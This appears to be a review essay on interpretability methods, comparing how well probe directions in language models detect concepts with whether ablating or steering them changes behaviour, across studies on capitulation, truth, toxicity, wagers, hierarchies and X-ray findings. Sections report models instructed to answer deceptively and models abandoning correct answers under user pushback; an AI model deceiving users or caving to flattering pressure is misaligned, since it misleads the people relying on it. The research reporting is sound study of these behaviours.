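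Removing a direction may also remove other information. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) studied medical questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong after long reasoning. Erasing the direction for these failures lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, while ten random erasures raised it by an average of 0.3 points. But the direction largely coincided with the general direction from wrong answers to right ones, so the drop doesn't show that the model uses information about this particular kind of failure.

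Conversely, ablation can have no effect because the model represents the concept along other directions too. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) built two directions in Gemma 2-2B that each almost perfectly separated questions about real things from questions about invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". The cosine between the two directions was only 0.11, so removing one would leave the other nearly intact.

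### When steering misleads

A strong enough push along almost any direction will change the output. When Galeone and colleagues pushed Gemma too hard, it wrote "Paris Paris Paris". *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, uses a stricter test. It shifts the activation only until the probe gives the correct value for an altered scene, then compares the steered actions with those the model takes when it is given that scene.

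The result of a steering test also depends on how success is measured. Scherbakov and colleagues found that words associated with the target concept rose from 2.3% to 4.0% of Qwen3-8B's output as they increased the steering strength, but they warn that more such words don't necessarily make a better response. Steering can also appear to fail because of the measure. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), small pushes along a truth direction had no consistent effect on how often a model told the truth to a rival. The rate was already zero before steering, so the test could not have detected a decrease.

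Steering can succeed even with a direction that detects the concept poorly. Galeone and colleagues built a refusal direction from the vectors that a model uses to compute the probabilities of its output words. They averaged the vectors for words that often begin a refusal ("No", "cannot") and subtracted the average for words that often begin an answer ("The", "Yes"). In a small test, adding the part of this direction at right angles to their detection direction raised the number of refusals from 12 to 16 on 20 questions about invented things. Yet the refusal direction separated invented from real things with an AUROC of only about 0.7. Steering with the difference of means made the model refuse less often, even though a probe perfectly separated the activations used to compute it.

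This is unsurprising because adding a word's output vector near the last layer makes the word more probable whether or not the model normally puts information along that vector. Gangloff found something similar with vectors that make a model write the names of mathematical concepts. Within a single chain of reasoning, such a vector predicted the first mention of its concept 64 tokens ahead with an AUROC of only 0.59.

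Researchers disagree about how common this split is. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports that the coordinates useful for detecting a concept hardly overlap with those useful for producing it. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) finds that directions for detecting a concept can often steer the model towards it as well, though the best direction for each purpose may differ greatly.

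### Giving up a correct answer

In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) combined a separation test with ablation to study capitulation, in which a model abandons its correct answer when the user objects. They tested eight models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families and fixed their hypotheses and thresholds before collecting data.

The models answered trivia questions from a pool of 568. After an answer, the user pushed back in one of four ways, each with five wordings: expressing doubt, citing an expert, showing distress or appealing to what other people think. A language model judged whether the model then committed to a wrong answer, which counted as a reversal, or kept the correct one. One of the researchers independently labelled 200 episodes and agreed with the judge on 81% of them.

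Models give up their answers to some questions more easily than others, so a plain difference of means might only separate hard questions from easy ones. Aamir and Bin Adil therefore used matched questions, on which a model reversed its answer under some types of pushback and kept it under others. They recorded activations at the last token before the second answer. For each question, they subtracted the average activation when the model kept its answer from the average when it reversed, then averaged these differences over questions. To compute the AUROC, they left out one question at a time and scored its episodes along a direction computed from the rest.

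A direction passed if its AUROC was at least 0.70 and more than two standard deviations above the average when labels were shuffled only among episodes of the same question. As a positive control, the same procedure had to separate episodes with pushback from those without it, which it did with an AUROC of 1.000 in all eight models.

| Model | Matched questions | AUROC at the best layer | Threshold from shuffled labels | Result |
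|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 17 | 0.678 | 0.686 | Fail |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61 | 0.632 | 0.580 | Fail |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 66 | 0.617 | 0.572 | Fail |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75 | 0.778 | 0.574 | Pass |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61 | 0.720 | 0.618 | Pass |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 84 | 0.569 | 0.559 | Fail |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84 | 0.655 | 0.603 | Fail |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84 | 0.710 | 0.602 | Pass |

Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a usable direction appears somewhere between three and eight billion parameters. Because the positive control passed, they take the failures in smaller models as evidence that those models have no such direction. But detecting that the user has sent an objection is far easier than detecting that the model is about to give in to it, so passing the control is weak evidence that the method could find a subtle direction. The AUROC is also the highest across all layers, which makes passing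 more likely and could easily account for the 0.01 by which Llama-3.1-8B cleared the threshold.

They then removed the direction at every layer in three models and repeated the exchanges with questions they had not used to compute the direction. They counted only questions that the model initially answered correctly both with and without the direction removed.

| Model | AUROC | Questions | Reversals before ablation | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
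|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | 97 | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 177 | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 150 | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

In Qwen2.5-7B, ablation removed about a quarter of the reversals. The share of replies that committed to no answer fell slightly, from 2.0% to 1.5%, so the drop in reversals was not simply due to more evasive replies.

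### How much three ablations can support

Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that the quality of a direction predicts whether the model uses it, but statistical significance does not. For example, the direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B clearly beat the shuffled-label baseline, but removing it had no detectable effect.

The ablation may still have had an effect in Qwen2.5-1.5B, since the interval includes a reduction of 4.8 points, the estimate for Qwen2.5-7B. The two estimates differ by 2.7 points, and their intervals imply a standard error of about the same size for this difference, so the data don't show that the better direction had a larger effect. The contrast with Llama-3.1-8B is clearer, at 6.2 points with a standard error of about 2.5. But Llama belongs to another model family, and 13% of its replies in this experiment got stuck in repetition, both with and without the ablation.

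Even if AUROC and effect were unrelated, the direction with the highest AUROC would have the largest effect of the three a third of the time. The other two directions are in the wrong order, since the estimated effect is more favourable at an AUROC of 0.632 than at 0.710. Qwen2.5-14B passed the test and would have been a fourth case, but Aamir and Bin Adil postponed the ablation their plan required there to limit costs.

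The result for Qwen2.5-7B is stronger than the general rule, but it also needs more controls. Aamir and Bin Adil didn't remove random directions from the same model, so we don't know how much removing an arbitrary direction would change its reversals. They also didn't test whether adding the direction produces more reversals.

The matched questions also have a weakness. Each question appeared once with each type of pushback, so a reversal and a hold on the same question always followed different types. Qwen2.5-7B reversed its answer after simple doubt but not after distress on 49 questions, and did the opposite on only 15. The direction could therefore partly encode the type of pushback. Shuffling the labels within questions does not rule this out, because it also breaks the link between the labels and the type of pushback. Directions computed separately for each type have cosines of 0.10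 to 0.50 with one another in this model, which suggests that the type of pushback is not the whole explanation.

An older result is also evidence against a general rule. Elazar and colleagues, who made ablation a standard check on probes in 2021, found that how well a probe recovers a property need not match how much the model depends on it, as Tiwari, Davis and colleagues recount in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026).

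### Truth features and next words

Tiwari and colleagues' study starts with a direction that the model uses. They told Gemma-2-9B to answer deceptively when asked whether factual statements were true or false, and tested a truth direction that separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. Removing this direction at one layer changed 18.1% of the answers.

They then asked which features of a sparse autoencoder carried this effect. They ranked the features by how well each one's decoder vector dᵢ aligned with the truth direction, and separately by how sensitive the answer was to the feature's activity fᵢ. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features. They removed sets of 16 features and counted the changed answers:

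| Features removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Those contributing most to the truth score, given how active they are | 17.6% |
| High on both lists | 12.1% |
| Most aligned with the truth direction | 6.1% |
| Answer most sensitive to them | 5.4% |
| Random | 0.8% |

Alignment with the truth direction w is a poor guide on its own because a feature contributes fᵢ(w · dᵢ) to the score, where fᵢ is the feature's activation and dᵢ is its direction. A well-aligned but rarely active feature contributes almost nothing. In this study, the gap between the direction's geometry and what the model does with it mostly disappears once the ranking takes activity into account. Removing features also didn't make the model honest. In one test of 800 statements, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "true" to "false", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

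Palit and colleagues found a sharper split in Gemma-2-2B between features that affect a toxicity probe and features that affect the next word. Removing features that mattered to the probe but not to the next word lowered the probe's average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next word. Removing features that mattered only to the next word always changed that word but hardly moved the score. A split was likely because the researchers had sorted the features by these two effects in advance. Removing the features that mattered to both lowered the score by 66 and changed 38% of the next words, so the model's representation of toxicity has some connection to its output. A concept may also affect later words without affecting the next one.

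### Wagers and family trees

Behavioural economics distinguishes losses on paper from settled losses, and people tend to take more risks after a loss on paper. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) computed a direction for this distinction in Gemma 3 4B from 756 pairs of prompts, with an outcome described as settled in one prompt and still open in the other. The settled prompt scored higher on the direction in 91% of 756 new pairs, and in 81% of pairs that asked the model to choose a wager or investment.

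They then added the direction at one layer while the model responded to 648 of these choices. The median change was zero at each of five strengths, both for the wager (1 to 1,000 Swiss francs) and for a risk rating (1 to 5). The average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs, whether they pushed towards "settled" or towards "open".

A positive control weakens this result. Walsh and Barkett also had the model classify each situation as settled or open, and compared the probabilities of the two labels. Steering should easily affect this answer, but the share labelled "settled" rose only from 14% to 20% with strong steering, and fell to 12% with steering in the opposite direction. The intervention changed only one layer and the last token, so it may have been ineffective. The wager result shows that this way of steering doesn't control the wagers, but it is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the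 distinction when choosing them.

Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, used a more effective intervention. They studied relations such as Tokyo being part of Japan, and computed a unit vector v for each parent category. To read the parent of "Tokyo", they picked the vector with the largest dot product with its activation. To change the parent from c to c′, they altered the activation at every layer:

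h ← h + β‖h‖(v_c′ − v_c)

The intervention succeeded if the model then gave the new parent a higher probability than the old one. In Llama 3.1 8B, it succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 0.14% for random directions of the same length. The next table gives the share of parents read correctly, followed by the share of successful interventions, for examples where all four models could name the parents.

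| Model | Locations | Persons | Organisms | Research topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.92 / 0.69 | 0.90 / 0.65 | 0.69 / 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 / 0.65 | 0.88 / 0.64 | 0.75 / 0.53 | 0.53 / 0.12 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.77 / 0.55 | 0.92 / 0.46 | 0.81 / 0.35 | 0.62 / 0.19 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.76 / 0.55 | 0.85 / 0.25 | 0.80 / 0.12 | 0.58 / 0.12 |

For organisms, the directions in Qwen3 14B were nearly as readable as those in the Llama models, but intervening on them rarely changed the answer. The model had answered these questions correctly, so it must use some information about the parent. It may carry that information along other directions or at other tokens.

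When the intervention worked, it sometimes also changed predictions that Sakata and colleagues had not directly targeted. After they changed the parent of the city of Tiberias from Israel to Morocco, Llama 3.1 8B also ranked Northern Africa above Western Asia and Africa above Asia. A direction that only made the model write "Morocco" would be less likely to change these rankings, although the vector for Morocco could also promote words associated with the country.

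### Forty-one findings in X-rays

The company Harrison.ai tested both reading and control for many concepts in a model that answers questions about X-rays and drafts reports (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026, *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*). They computed a difference of means for each of 17 findings in chest images and 24 in images of bones and joints. On held-out data, the chest findings had an average AUROC of 0.873 and an average d of 1.82, and the bone and joint findings had averages of 0.895 and 1.91.

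Mall and colleagues then took images without a finding, added or subtracted that finding's direction at every token, and measured how this changed the logit of the first token of the finding's name. A logit is the number from which a model computes a token's probability. Subtracting the direction lowered the logit for all 41 findings. Adding it raised the logit at both strengths they tried for 19 findings, and they call the directions for these findings bidirectional. They class the other 22 as dependable for detection and suppression.

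The evidence for suppression is weak. For 21 of those 22 findings, adding the direction also lowered the logit, at both strengths. For ankylosis (a stiff or fused joint), the logit fell by 9.91 when the direction was subtracted and by 9.74 when it was added. Each added or subtracted vector was at least as long as a typical activation, so it may have disrupted the model regardless of its direction. Adding random vectors of the same length would show how large this disruption is, but Mall and colleagues report no such control for steering.

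Comparing the effects of adding and subtracting a direction at the same strength removes any disruption common to both. At the strength used for both, the logit was higher after adding the direction than after subtracting it for 36 of the 41 findings. By this measure, most of the directions influence the output as expected. These 36 results are not independent, because related findings have similar directions.

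These results also bear on whether a high AUROC predicts use:

| Images | Mean AUROC of bidirectional findings | Mean AUROC of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Chest | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Bones and joints | 0.87 | 0.92 |

In chest images, the directions that separated the examples better were also easier to use for steering, as Aamir and Bin Adil would expect. In bone and joint images, the directions that separated the examples better were harder to use for steering. The direction for a bone cyst had an AUROC of 0.985, but adding it lowered the logit by 7.4. The direction for a dislocation had an AUROC of only 0.813, but it could steer the logit both up and down.

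### Is unused information a representation?

Neuroscientists had a similar dispute about brain scans. Many of them trained classifiers to predict what a person was seeing from patterns of activity in a brain region, and took success as evidence that the region represented what the person saw. J. Brendan Ritchie, David Kaplan and Colin Klein called this inference the "decoder's dictum" in *Decoding the Brain* (2019) and rejected it, because a classifier can use information that the brain does not.

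One defence is to allow only linear classifiers. A neuron can compute something like a weighted sum of its inputs, so whatever a linear classifier finds should at least be available to the next stage of processing. Ritchie and his co-authors reply that available information may still go unused, and that researchers need to connect it to behaviour, for example by checking whether people respond faster when their brain activity lies further from the classifier's boundary. Walsh and Barkett ran a similar test, without steering, and found that pairs of prompts with a larger difference in score did not have a larger difference in wagers (r = 0.07).

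The philosophical disagreement is partly about what "represent" means. A tree's rings carry information about its age, but nothing in the tree uses them to track its age. On a purely informational view, the rings could still count as a representation. Philosophers such as Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan also require the information to have a function in the system that carries it. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), Jacqueline Harding applies this idea to language models. On Harding's account, an activation represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information for its task, and the activation can misrepresent the property. Probes test the first condition. Ablation bears on the second, and steering bears on the third because it can make the model act as if the text were different.

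Under this definition, whether a model represents a concept depends on the task, because the model may use the concept to answer one question and ignore it for another. A direction the model doesn't use can still be useful. Someone who wants to know whether a text is toxic needs a score that tracks toxicity, whether or not the model uses the same direction. Klein's nuisance tests assess directions as measures of this kind. The bone-cyst direction might also help flag X-rays for a second look, even though adding it did not make the model more likely to name a cyst.

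In Liu's medical study, none of 29 ways of steering reliably corrected the model's errors on 1,273 questions, although steering a refusal direction with the same code worked. A probe for whether an answer was correct still reached an AUROC of 0.610 on a separate test set, compared with at most 0.569 for five other measures of uncertainty. That small advantage can help a system decide which answers to withhold.
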